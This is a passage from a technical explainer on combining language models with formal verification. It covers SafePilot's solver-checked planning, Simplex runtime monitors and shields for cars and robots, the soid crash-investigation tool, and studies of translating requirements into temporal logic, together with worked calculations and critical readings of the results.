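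The language model next writes a complete plan, which two tools check. Z3 checks conditions on individual steps, for example that a robot arm is empty before it picks up a block. Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, checks rules about order. If the plan breaks a rule, SafePilot sends the model a new prompt containing the rejected plan and the rule it broke, stated in English. For some rules, the prompt also gives the number of the faulty step. The model then writes a new plan from the beginning, and the process repeats until a plan passes or the model reaches the attempt limit, which was 20 in the main experiments.

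In one example, a driver starts in city A and has to reach F and G. Roads connect A with B and E, B with C and F, E with D, and F with G. The driver must have been to C and D before going to G. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo were the language models in the experiments, and the first plan in this example was

A → B → C → B → F → G

Every road on this route exists, so the conditions on individual steps hold. But the driver reaches G without having been to D, and Spot rejects the plan. After receiving the broken rule, the model proposed

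A → B → C → B → A → E → D → E → A → B → F → G

This route passes. It takes eleven moves, and visiting D first would take only nine, but the shortest route was not required.

The formula for this rule was G((not g) U (c and d)), where each lowercase letter means that the driver has already been to the corresponding city. If the letters meant that the driver is in that city now, the formula would require the driver to be in C and D at once. The expert who reviews the formulas has to catch such mistakes, because neither checker can.

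### How SafePilot divides a task

Before asking for a plan, SafePilot estimates whether the task is too hard for the model. It averages the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer and compares the result with a threshold the user sets. A bad estimate only wastes attempts, because the checkers still examine every plan.

If the average is low, SafePilot splits the goal at the word "and". For "reach F and reach G", it first prompts the model for a plan to reach F, then for a plan to reach G from where the first plan ends. Each partial plan must pass the checkers. If the model fails three times on the same sub-goal from the same state, SafePilot returns to the previous sub-goal and prompts the model for a different plan, which may end in a better starting position.

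The checkers also examine the combined plan, because partial plans that are correct separately may interfere with each other. For example, a robot arm building two towers of blocks might take a block from the first tower to build the second. If the combined plan fails this check, or if the sub-goals clearly depend on each other, SafePilot gives the language model the partial plans as worked examples and asks it to solve the whole task.

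### What the experiments show

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 route problems with 7 to 15 cities and on 50 problems from Blocksworld, a classic planning exercise in which a robot arm rearranges 5 to 13 blocks. The arm can hold one block at a time and move only blocks with nothing on top of them. In one rejected plan, the model tried to put block 5 on block 3 while block 2 was still there. The next prompt identified that step as a violation of the precondition for stacking. The corrected twelve-step plan moved block 2 out of the way first.

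SafePilot solved more problems of each kind than three reduced versions of it. One version never divides the task. Another also leaves the task whole, and tells the model only that its plan was invalid. The last gives the model a single attempt. On Blocksworld, SafePilot's lead was greatest when there were many blocks, although its own success rate also fell noticeably on those problems. The single-attempt version solved almost none of the larger Blocksworld problems.

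The most informative comparison is between the two middle versions, which had the same number of attempts. The model that received an explanation solved noticeably more Blocksworld problems than the one told only that its plan was invalid. Cao and colleagues found the same with Lean's error messages. The benefit of dividing the task is harder to judge, because SafePilot allows a fresh set of attempts for each sub-goal, and Xu and colleagues also found that raising the limit on attempts from 10 to 20 and 30 produced more successes. Each problem size had only ten problems, so a single problem changes a success rate by ten percentage points. Both language models were also old by March 2026, when the paper appeared, and a current model would probably need less help.

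The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. A robot can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most 48 actions with 13 blocks, so a few lines of ordinary code would have solved all 50 problems. Xu and colleagues argue that conventional planners need experts to formalise each task, while a language model can work from English. But SafePilot also needs an expert to review the formulas, and the formulas for picking up and stacking blocks already contain most of what a conventional planner would need. A language model should be more useful for tasks that are hard to formalise, but the experiments do not include any.

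### What a checked plan guarantees

Any plan SafePilot returns obeys the approved formulas in the symbolic description of the task, but SafePilot may also report failure when a good plan exists. Xu and colleagues compare it with two earlier planners. Jha and colleagues (2023) also had a solver check complete plans and return counterexamples, but it checked only conditions on states and steps, not rules about order. Yang and colleagues (2024) used LTL and checked each step as the language model produced it, so the robot never takes a step that breaks a rule. According to Xu and colleagues, however, a series of permitted steps can lead to a dead end. For example, the robot might enter a room whose only exit leads through a forbidden corridor.

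A planner by Wang and colleagues (2023) gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and its users have to divide the task themselves.

All of these guarantees assume that actions have their expected effects. SafePilot's check, for example, assumes that "stack block 5 on block 3" always works. Xu and colleagues also ran a SafePilot plan on a real six-joint robot arm, which rearranged the blocks successfully. If the arm had dropped block 5, the blocks would no longer have been where the check assumed, and the guarantees would not have covered the remaining steps.

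Xu and colleagues do not report how long planning took, but 20 calls to a language model at an assumed five seconds each would take 100 seconds. The arm could wait for its plan, but a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover two kilometres in that time.

### Letting an unverified controller drive

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines that must act immediately. It uses two controllers. The advanced controller performs well but is too complicated to verify, and it may contain a neural network or follow a language model's plan. The safe controller is simple enough to verify and may do little more than brake. A runtime monitor reads the machine's state at regular intervals, and a switch gives control to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. The agenda paper by Zheng and colleagues recommends this arrangement for cars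 and drones with learned components.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Take a car that approaches a stationary lorry at v = 20 m/s. The safe controller brakes at b = 5 m/s², so the car needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. A monitor that waits until the gap has shrunk to 40 metres will switch too late. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.4 seconds to take effect. For up to τ = 0.5 seconds after a check, then, the advanced controller's last commands may still determine the car's motion. In the worst case it accelerates as hard as the engine allows, say at A = 2 m/s². The gap must therefore be at least

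vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms add up to 10.25 metres, the distance the car covers before the brakes act. By then the car is travelling at 21 m/s and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The total is about 54.4 metres.

If the gap is at least this large, the monitor can leave the advanced controller in charge until the next check, because the safe controller will still be able to stop the car then. Otherwise, the monitor must switch to the safe controller now. With a threshold of 40 metres, the car could be only 29.75 metres from the lorry when the brakes take effect, and it would hit the lorry at about 12 m/s (43 km/h).

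This calculation depends on the advanced controller only through A, the engine's maximum acceleration. The car stops in time whatever commands the language model sends, even random ones, so nothing has to be proved about the model. A late command is no more dangerous than a wrong one, because the monitor does not wait for it.

Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch, the safe controller and the figures for acceleration, braking and delay. The sensors also have to be accurate, since the monitor will not switch to the safe controller if it receives a reading of 80 metres when the gap is 40. The advanced controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. A verified operating-system kernel such as seL4 can provide some of this separation.

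### What the safe controller costs

The safety margin can make the monitor take over unnecessarily. An excellent advanced controller might start braking at 45 metres and stop comfortably, but the monitor will already have taken over at 54. If the monitor checked only once a second, τ would be 1.4 seconds and the threshold would rise to about 82 metres. In traffic, other cars would keep moving into a gap that large, and the safe controller would brake repeatedly.

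Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it regains control as soon as the gap exceeds the threshold by a centimetre, it may accelerate and be overridden again at the next check, and the car will alternate between accelerating and braking. A common remedy is to require a larger gap for returning control than for taking it away.

Simplex also needs a safe controller that can bring the machine to safety. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out. A car can stop on an empty road, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway is dangerous, so the safe controller has to find the hard shoulder. That requires perception and planning, which make the controller much harder to verify.

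A runtime monitor can also watch for violations of the planner's rules. The automaton that checked the drone's plan against the landing rule can also read events during the flight, so it no longer has to assume that the photograph will show a clear site. However, it reports a violation only when the drone is already below 30 metres. To prevent the violation, the monitor has to act while the drone can still stop its descent above 30 metres, which requires the same calculation as for the car. Some rules can never trigger an alarm. For example, "F landed" means that the drone eventually lands, and no finite flight can violate it because the drone might still land later. To make the monitor useful, engineers would replace this rule with a deadline, such as landing within ten minutes.

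### Blocking a single action

Shielding is a less drastic intervention. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. A shield checks each action the controller proposes. If the action could lead to a violation, the shield substitutes a permitted one and returns control at the next step.

A shield has to check further ahead than the next moment. For example, a warehouse robot can move at 0, 1 or 2 cells per second and can change its speed by at most one each second. It is moving at speed 2 towards a wall, with two free cells in front of it, when a language model outputs a command to keep that speed. A check that only covers collisions during the next second would allow the command, because the robot would end that second in the last free cell. But it would still be moving at speed 2 and could only slow to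 1 in the following second, so it would hit the wall.

Engineers can find such traps in advance by working backwards. A program first marks every state in which the robot has hit something. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. In the example, the program marks "no free cells, speed 2" in the first round and finds nothing new in the second. The shield then blocks every action that leads to a marked state. With two free cells and a speed of 2, the only permitted action is to slow down to 1.

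If people may walk through the warehouse, the program also has to consider their moves. It marks a state if, for every action of the robot, some movement by a person could lead to a marked state. This is the game between Angel and Demon from the previous section with finitely many states, and the unmarked states correspond to a control envelope for continuous motion.

The method also removes the weakness that Xu and colleagues saw in checking a plan step by step, at least for safety, because the robot never enters a state from which it cannot continue safely. It may still fail to reach its goal, since it can remain safe by standing in front of the wall indefinitely.

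The number of states is the main limit on computing a shield. The robot has a few dozen, but even a coarse description of a drone has a trillion, so engineers compute shields for simplified models. Someone then has to show that an action that is safe in the simplified model is also safe for the drone. A coarse model also makes the shield restrict the controller more than necessary. If the warehouse robot knew its position only to within two cells, it would have to slow down two cells earlier.

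### Calculating what could happen next

The car's threshold of 54.4 metres assumes that the car may accelerate at any moment, which is too cautious if the car is already braking. Real-time reachability avoids some of this caution by calculating, during operation, a set containing every state the machine could reach in the near future.

Suppose the advanced controller is already braking gently and the monitor can rely on this command staying in force until the next check. The sensors show a speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s and a deceleration between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s². If this deceleration lasts for the half second until the full brakes take effect, the car will travel at most 9.94 metres in that time and slow to at most 19.25 m/s. From that speed it can stop in 37.1 metres. If the measured gap may also be wrong by a metre, the car needs a measured gap of 48 metres. The advanced controller can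 therefore stay in control until the gap is six metres smaller than the fixed threshold, even though that threshold assumed perfect sensors.

For a car moving in a straight line, a formula is enough for this calculation. For a drone in wind there is usually no such formula, so the program has to enclose the possible states in boxes and calculate how the boxes move and grow. This resembles the interval methods that solvers use, but here the calculation must finish before the next check. In 2014, Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson and colleagues described a method for Simplex that quickly computes a rough set of possible states and refines it while time remains. If time runs out early, the set is larger than necessary, so the monitor may switch without need, but it will not miss a danger that the model of the machine includes.

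The calculation can also use current conditions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor can use this figure immediately, and the same gentle braking would require a gap of nearly 73 metres instead of 48. Engineers who use one fixed threshold have to set it for the worst road they will allow the car to drive on.

### Questioning a car after a crash

These methods can prevent only accidents that engineers described in advance. After an accident, investigators may want to know something that nobody wrote into a specification, such as whether the car took a reasonable or a reckless risk. The answer can affect how severely the law treats the company responsible for the car.

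*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes soid, a tool for such investigations. In its example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way. Another car is signalling a right turn but drives straight on, and the two collide. The log shows what the self-driving car perceived and did, but it doesn't answer the counterfactual question of what the car would have done if the other driver had not signalled.

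To answer it, soid uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of some of its input values. Here is an invented program for a car at a junction:

```
if signal = right:    go
else if gap > 20:     go
else:                 wait
```

When symbolic execution reaches a condition that could be true or false, it follows both branches and records what each one assumes. The program above has three paths, which together give the formula

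```
(signal = right and go)
or (signal ≠ right and gap > 20 and go)
or (signal ≠ right and gap ≤ 20 and wait)
```

Suppose the log records that the other driver was signalling right, the gap was 12 metres and the car went. The investigator asks whether the car could have waited at the same gap if the signal could be anything. The solver adds "gap = 12" and "wait" to the formula and returns *sat*, with a signal for driving straight on, so the car would have waited for a driver who was not signalling a turn. *Unsat* would have meant that the car would have gone whatever the signal was.

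Judson and colleagues tried this on three simulated cars that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the "standard" car for speed and heavily penalised it for crashes. They rewarded the "impatient" car only for speed, and the "pathological" car mainly for causing crashes. All three entered the junction. The investigator asked whether each would always have done so under other circumstances, and Z3 gave these answers:

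| Car | Did it enter the junction? | Would it have entered with any signal from the other car? | Would it have entered with any signal and the other car anywhere on a short stretch of road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathological | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approximate time per car | 4 seconds | 8 seconds | 3 to 4 minutes |

The signal changed only the standard car's behavior, which fits the explanation that this car entered because it expected the other car to turn. The impatient car always drove on. The pathological car ignored the signal but waited when the other car was in some positions, which is consistent with waiting for an opportunity to crash.

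These interpretations go beyond the solver's answers. A careful driver also waits in some positions, and so did the standard car. The investigator has to combine several answers, and Judson and colleagues already knew how they had trained each car. An investigator who didn't know this might need to ask many more questions to reach the same conclusion, or might reach a different one.

Questions about ranges of positions are slow because they lead to more possible paths through the program, 19 compared with 3 for questions about the signal. Adding a third car that did not affect the decision left the number of paths at 3 but doubled the time to about 16 seconds.

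An advantage of soid is that it examines the whole decision program, not just the learned part. In a second example, a program estimated a person's diabetes risk from measurements that included height and weight. The learned decision rules required metric units, but the program received pounds and inches, so it classified someone at high risk as low risk. Analyzing the learned rules alone would not have revealed this error. In four seconds, soid showed that a different weight would have changed the result, which points the investigator towards the error.

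The answers are reliable only if the investigator receives an accurate log and an accurate copy of the car's program. A manufacturer could supply a different program from the one in the car, so Judson and colleagues suggest combining soid with tamper-resistant logs. They also leave the physical world out of the analysis, so the solver establishes what the car would have decided at that moment, but not whether the crash would still have happened.

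In *soid* (2024), Judson, Elacqua and colleagues described a web interface for lawyers and regulators who do not write formulas. The user moves a slider to the critical moment in the log, uses menus to change a car's signal or position, and asks whether the car might or would have stopped. The reply includes a concrete example if one exists.

None of this uses a language model. The cars learned by a much simpler method, a person chooses the questions, and Z3 computes the answers. Piskac, who helped develop soid, presented it in the same keynote as her work on language models, but the summary in the seminar report by Zheng and colleagues connects language models only with the other projects. A language model could translate a lawyer's questions into formulas, but someone would have to check the translation.

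The tool would be much harder to use on a language model that was driving the car. Judson and colleagues leave support for deep neural networks, even ones much smaller than a language model, to future work. The tool also assumes that the program always makes the same decision in the same situation, but a language model usually does not. If the model had only written the car's rules before the journey, those rules would be an ordinary program, and an investigator could use the tool on them in the same way as for the three cars.

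## Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A lawyer's question about a crash has to become a formula before Z3 can answer it, and so does every requirement in the previous sections. No checker can confirm that the formula means what the lawyer meant, because a solver or theorem prover only relates formal objects to each other, such as a braking rule to a safety condition. The requirement behind the safety condition is an English sentence or an idea in an engineer's head, which a solver can't take as input. Someone could write the requirement as a second formula and have the solver compare the two, but the second formula could also misstate the requirement.

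The seminar report by Zheng and colleagues calls this problem the specification bottleneck. Participants found that obtaining a complete, precise and meaningful specification is often the hard part, and that "avoid collisions" is far too weak to serve as one. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural language into formal statements, is a possible remedy, since language models write formulas quickly and cheaply.

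### Three ways to keep a safe distance

Suppose a car must "keep a safe distance from pedestrians". Let d be the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian and v the car's speed in metres per second. Here are three translations:

1. G (d ≥ 2)
2. G (d ≥ v²/10 + 2)
3. G (d < 2 → F≤1 (v = 0))

The first requires the car to stay at least two metres from everyone at all times. The second is the braking rule from the lorry example, applied to people. The third allows people to come close, but the car must then be stationary at some moment within the next second (F≤1 is the operator F with a one-second time limit).

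Two ordinary situations are enough to tell all three apart:

| Situation | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car waits at a crossing, and a pedestrian walks past one metre from its bumper | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| The car drives down a street at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and passes someone on the pavement at a distance of three metres | Kept | Broken | Kept |

None of the three is quite right. Rule 1 blames a stationary car for what a pedestrian does. Rule 2 requires 21.6 metres at 50 km/h, which would rule out that speed in most towns. Rule 3 allows the car to drive straight at someone until they are two metres apart, and by then it needs 2.8 seconds to stop. A solver could check a controller against any of them, and the proof would be equally valid each time. Whoever wrote the sentence has to decide which rule is closest, and may never have thought about the waiting car. (All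 three rules also assume that the car knows where the pedestrians are, which is a separate problem.)

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A formula can also be wrong in a way that makes it easier to prove. Suppose an engineer writes "if a pedestrian is within 20 metres and the speed is above 30, the car brakes":

G ((d < 20 and v > 30) → brake)

The engineer meant kilometres per hour, but v is in metres per second and this car cannot exceed 20 m/s, so the condition is never true. To check the rule, the solver searches for a state in which the condition is true and the car does not brake. No such state exists, so the solver returns *unsat* and the rule passes, as it would even if the car had no brakes. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true.

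A vacuity check catches this. The engineer asks the solver whether the condition can occur. Here, *unsat* signals a problem because it means the condition can never occur. A more general version replaces "brake" with "false" and runs the proof again. If the rule still holds, the proof didn't depend on braking. But the check only detects conditions that never occur. If the car could reach 35 m/s, the rule would pass the vacuity check and still let the car drive past pedestrians at 100 km/h without braking.

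Contradictory assumptions cause the same problem on a larger scale, because everything follows from a contradiction. If engineers assume both that the road is always dry and that it is sometimes wet, the solver will confirm any safety claim. They can guard against this with a satisfiability check, which looks for one situation in which all the assumptions and rules hold together. This test is also weak. Rule 1 passes because an empty street satisfies it, but no controller can enforce the rule against a pedestrian who walks up to the car. To discover this, engineers have to treat the rule as a game like the one between Angel and Demon, with the pedestrian on Demon's side.

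In their agenda paper, Zheng and colleagues call for checking the syntax, types and satisfiability of every specification that a language model generates. They also want engineers to be able to trace each formula to a requirement and compare it with the system's observed behaviour. Only the tracing and the comparison concern meaning. The comparison can mislead if the system has a bug, because a correct formula will then disagree with the observed behaviour.

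### How well models translate spacecraft requirements

Researchers have mostly tested translation on short sentences such as "Once red, the light cannot become green next", in which nearly every word corresponds to a logical symbol, but engineers write longer ones. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems, which averaged 44 tokens, compared with 15 in the academic tests. They asked GPT-4o to translate each one into LTL, and experts judged 49 of the 112 formulas correct. The model found 98.5% of the basic statements, such as "the temperature exceeds 50", but mostly made mistakes in combining them.

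They then had the model break each sentence into a tree, with the overall scope at the top and the basic statements at the bottom, and wrote an ordinary program to turn the tree into a formula. This raised the score to 99 of 112. An engineer can inspect the tree as a diagram before the program translates it, although nobody did so in these tests.

What "correct" means here is agreement with a reference formula that two experts had written and a senior engineer had reviewed. One published example shows that this standard is debatable. The requirement concerns a navigation system with two inertial modules. While it uses both, the angle it works with must be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o wrote

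G ((dual and not single and not gps) → average)

and the reference is

G (dual → (average U (single or gps)))

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as wrong because it lacks the operator U ("until"). But as in the drone's landing rule, U adds a hidden requirement that one of the two events must eventually happen. A spacecraft that works perfectly on both modules for its whole life, without GPS, would therefore violate the reference formula. The English sentence doesn't require this, and neither does GPT-4o's formula, which seems closer to the sentence than the expert version. One example doesn't overturn the overall result, but it shows that experts make this kind of mistake too, in a formula that several of them had looked at.

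The 112 requirements also exclude any with an explicit time limit, such as a response within five seconds, because plain LTL has no clock. These scores therefore don't cover rules like the third pedestrian rule, which are common in machines that have to brake.

### A dictionary and a set of templates

Several of the same researchers worked on a second system, the software that turns a satellite back towards the Sun after it has lost its orientation (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*). The software's requirements document has 38 pages and 79 requirements. Experts translated 76 and set aside the other three as general summaries with nothing to check.

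Here is how the system handles one requirement. If the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation network, is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the navigation computer must immediately switch to the star tracker. The system looks up the technical phrases in a data dictionary, which gives the program variable for each: flagBD for the signal, deTCount for the timer and flagSTS for the star tracker. The language model then rewrites the sentence to fit one of a few templates, in this case "In [mode] the component shall immediately satisfy: if [condition] then [response]". A fixed program turns the result into

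G ((subMode = INM and flagBD = FALSE and deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE)

An earlier tool based on language models produced G((a and b) → F c) for such a requirement. This formula omits the 12.8 seconds, so a computer that switches ten years later would satisfy it.

With GPT-4o, this system translated 67 of the 76 requirements correctly. The same model translated 27 correctly when given a plain request. Without the dictionary the system got 53 right, and without the templates it got 41. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better on its own.

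The dictionary and templates also fix some meanings in advance. The formula above relies on deTCount to measure how long the signal has been missing. If a programmer resets that timer in the wrong place, the software can satisfy the formula but still break the requirement. The templates define "immediately" as "at the same moment", so a computer that completes the switch one control cycle later breaks the rule. The engineers may well have wanted this, but the template designers made the choice for them. Dictionary entries can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues translate "the rotation has been slow for 44.8 seconds" as dwCount > 44.8 in their text but as dwCount ≤ 44.8 in a figure.

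The system also wrote formulas for the three summaries that had nothing to check. Of its 79 formulas, 12 were wrong or should not have existed, about one in seven. The researchers ran the 67 correct ones through a tool that checks recorded runs of the software, and 63 passed. They could pick out the correct formulas because they had the experts' translations. On a new project without such translations, all 79 would go to the checker.

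### Grammars of formal uncertainty

Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, looked in the formulas themselves for signs that they are likely to be wrong. Their tasks are reasoning questions with known answers, not engineering requirements. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. ProntoQA and ProofWriter state some facts and rules in simple English and ask whether a conclusion is true. FOLIO does the same with harder sentences that experts wrote.

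Five language models answered each question in two ways. They either reasoned in ordinary text or wrote a program for an SMT solver, which Z3 then ran. The arrows in this table go from the accuracy of the text answers to the accuracy of the SMT programs:

| Model | StrategyQA | ProntoQA (true statements only) | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 89% → 94% | 95% → 50% |
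| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% → 67% | 100% → 45% | 81% → 58% | 93% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% → 78% | 99% → 74% | 94% → 49% (partial run) | 93% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% → 54% | 98% → 90% | 49% → 67% | 90% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 68% → 45% | 100% → 100% | 41% → 75% | 90% → 73% |

Adding a solver lowered accuracy in most of the 20 cases and clearly raised it in only three, all on ProofWriter. ProofWriter questions state every fact and rule in simple sentences, so translating them is almost mechanical. The biggest gain, about 35 points, came from a model whose text answers had been worse than guessing. On StrategyQA the model must also supply the facts, and Z3 cannot check whether they are true.

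For safety, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. On FOLIO, Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs gave the answer "true" for all 42 false statements. When the model answered in ordinary text, it got only five of them wrong. A likely reason is that this setup counts *sat* as "true" and *unsat* as "false". Leaving out a premise removes constraints, which can turn *unsat* into *sat* but never the reverse. A missing premise can therefore make a false statement come out as "true", even if Z3 makes no mistake.

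### Measuring doubt in a formula

Ganguly and colleagues found that the probabilities DeepSeek-V3 gave to each token as it wrote were not much use for spotting wrong programs. It was the only one of the five models for which these probabilities were available. They judged each token-based measure of uncertainty by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. The measures scored between 0.52 and 0.70, where random guessing would score 0.5.

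The alternative is to have the model write several programs for the same question and see how much their structure varies. The grammar of the SMT language lists the ways to build each kind of expression. A program counts how often the model used each way and turns the counts into probabilities. For a choice with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a model uses two constructions equally often, H is 1 bit. If it uses one of them nine times out of ten, H is 0.47 bits. The grammar entropy is the average of H over the whole grammar, and a high value means that the model has no settled way to write the statement. The researchers tried 25 measures, including how deeply expressions nest and how often repeated attempts lead to the same answer, and combined them with a small statistical model.

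One of their own examples shows what such counts can miss. "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed" has two readings, because hard work may be required of both groups or only of the physics students. Both formulas contain one "or", one "and" and one implication, so simple counts of grammar rules are the same for both. A solver would immediately distinguish them by finding a case where they differ, such as a math student who neither works hard nor succeeds.

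The measures become useful if the system declines to answer when its uncertainty is high and passes the question to a person. These are the results for the combined measure:

| Model and task | Wrong if it always answers | Share it declines | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 1.1% | 5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 22% | 10% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 18.7% | 5% | 16.0% |
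| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | 37% | 5% | 33.7% |

Ganguly and colleagues summarise such results as error reductions of 14 to 100%. The 100% comes from the first row, where the 1.1% error rate appears to be a single wrong answer out of 94, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do on the next thousand questions. In the last row the reduction is only 9%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, plain agreement between repeated SMT programs cut the errors from 18.7% to 10.6%, which was better than the combined measure, but it declined more of the questions (20%). The researchers also report the best cut-off for each measure, whereas an engineer has to choose one before knowing which answers are wrong.

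Even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that the formulas were faithful. A yes-or-no answer can be right by luck, and a formula that answers one question correctly may give the wrong answer in another situation. An engineer who adopts a formula as a specification relies on it in every situation.

### Ways to catch a wrong translation

Disagreement between translations is more informative if a solver explains it. Suppose a model translates the pedestrian sentence twice and produces rules 1 and 2. The engineer asks for a state that satisfies one and violates the other:

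```
d ≥ 2
d < v²/10 + 2
```

Suppose the solver returns v = 14 and d = 3. The engineer can then ask a road-safety official whether a car may pass someone at three metres while doing 50 km/h, and the official can answer without knowing any logic. If the solver returns *unsat* in both directions, the two translations are equivalent and there is no such case to ask about, but they may still share a mistake. If every translation ignores the waiting car, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

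*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic (2026)* measures this kind of consistency by checking how often off-the-shelf models produce equivalent formulas for the same requirement. It also discusses ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline so that people who cannot read temporal logic can see what has to happen when. A picture or a few example runs can quickly expose a misplaced "next" or "until". However, nobody can look at every run, so these checks are tests of the formula and can miss errors.

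Another option is back-translation, in which a second model that has not seen the requirement translates the formula into English, and someone compares the result with the original requirement. This works well for catching missing conditions and wrong numbers, but it is weaker for mistakes that are hard to see in English. A model would probably translate the spacecraft formula as "the angle is the weighted average until the system switches to a single module or GPS returns", which sounds right but again omits the formula's requirement that one of these events must eventually happen. Explanations by the model that wrote the formula are no more reliable, as AutoReal-Prover's wrong explanations of valid proofs showed.

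Restricted languages, such as the satellite templates, allow fewer kinds of mistake. At the seminar, Xi Zheng of Macquarie University described models that extract specifications from traffic rules and accident reports and turn them into driving scenarios for a simulator. TARGET does this for traffic rules and SAFE for accident reports. A small language for roads, vehicles and manoeuvres makes a nonsensical scenario easy to reject. But a requirement that does not fit the language has to be left out or forced into the wrong form, as happened with the three satellite summaries. Mistakes are also less serious in simulation testing than in verification, where a mistranslated specification leads to a proof of the wrong claim. A mistranslated traffic rule leads to a misleading test, which an engineer may notice when watching the simulation.

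Retrieval gives the model good examples to copy. At the seminar, Vijay Ganesh of Georgia Tech described embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) trained so that informal and formal proofs with the same meaning lie close together. ProofBridge, from his group, uses them to find related formal proofs when it translates an informal proof into Lean. A bad match does little harm to a proof, because Lean can reject the result, but it can give a specification the wrong meaning. "At least two metres" and "at most two metres" are nearly the same text, and if the model copies the wrong example, it produces a valid formula that a checker will accept.

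### Leaving legal terms undefined

Some requirements contain words that an engineer could not define. Traffic law may require a driver to give way to a pedestrian who is "about to cross", and courts argue about such phrases. Scott Shapiro of Yale Law School and Ruzica Piskac presented a way to reason about regulations without settling what such phrases mean. According to the seminar report by Zheng and colleagues, a language model translates the regulation and a user's question into logic, representing abstract legal concepts as uninterpreted functions. An SMT solver then checks compliance and produces an explanation. The method is intended for tax, insurance and company compliance.

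An uninterpreted function is a symbol about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. In the traffic example, the rule becomes

about_to_cross(p) → gives_way(car, p)

If the facts include about_to_cross(Anna) and the car did not give way to Anna, the solver reports a violation. If the facts do not include Anna's intentions, it can report that the case depends on them. It can also find two regulations that contradict each other whatever "about to cross" means. It cannot determine whether Anna was about to cross when she was standing at the kerb looking at her phone.

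This division of work is transparent because the formula shows exactly where someone has to make a judgement. The translation can still go wrong around the undefined terms, for example by dropping an exception or using two symbols for one concept. The seminar report gives no measurements of how often this happens.

Amazon offers a similar commercial service, called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with logical rules drawn from a company's documents. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of errors such a service makes. On a version of ProntoQA with both true and false statements, the SMT programs written by DeepSeek-R1 accepted no statements, true or false, and their accuracy was 48%. A buyer needs to know how often the service accepts false statements and how often it fails to accept true ones. The buyer also needs to know who checked that the rules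 match the documents, because the service can apply a rule correctly even if the rule itself is wrong.

### Do models remove the bottleneck or move it?

The case for optimism is that few people have the skills to write temporal logic, and language models now do most of that writing. In the satellite study, a 38-page document yielded 67 usable formulas without manual editing. Seminar participants counted translation into formal specifications among the most useful jobs for language models.

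The other view is that the work has only shifted from writing formulas to reviewing them. Someone has to read all 79 formulas to find the 12 bad ones, which are syntactically valid and look like the rest. Ma and colleagues note that a complete spacecraft often has more than 1,000 requirements. At the same rate, 1,000 requirements would produce about 150 bad formulas, and a reviewer who caught nine out of ten would miss about 15. The system also depended on aerospace engineers, who had already reviewed and corrected a dictionary built from eight previous projects.

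Neither spacecraft study shows how often experts make mistakes without help. In both, experts translated the requirements independently and then discussed their differences, but the studies don't report how often they differed. If experts also misread one requirement in seven on a first attempt, using a model's draft saves a lot of typing without lowering quality. But if they misread only one in a hundred, the draft may not be worth using, because reviewers who see mostly correct formulas tend to stop looking closely.

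This evidence favors the second view, though the first is right about the effort drafting takes. Zheng and colleagues also favor the second view in their agenda paper, where models help produce specifications but do not validate them. They treat specifications as versioned documents that must change with the machine and its surroundings, so the review has to be repeated. For example, a distance rule that suits a motorway needs another review before the car enters a town, where pedestrians cross close in front of it.

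## What does a proof cover when neural networks sense the physical world?

Even if every formula means what the engineers intended, a proof that a car stops for pedestrians depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the symbols in the software's description of the road match the actual scene, so that a person in the road also appears in the description. The second is that the equations match the car's physical behavior, so that a car that is supposed to lose 5 m/s of speed every second does so.

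### A missing pedestrian and a wet road

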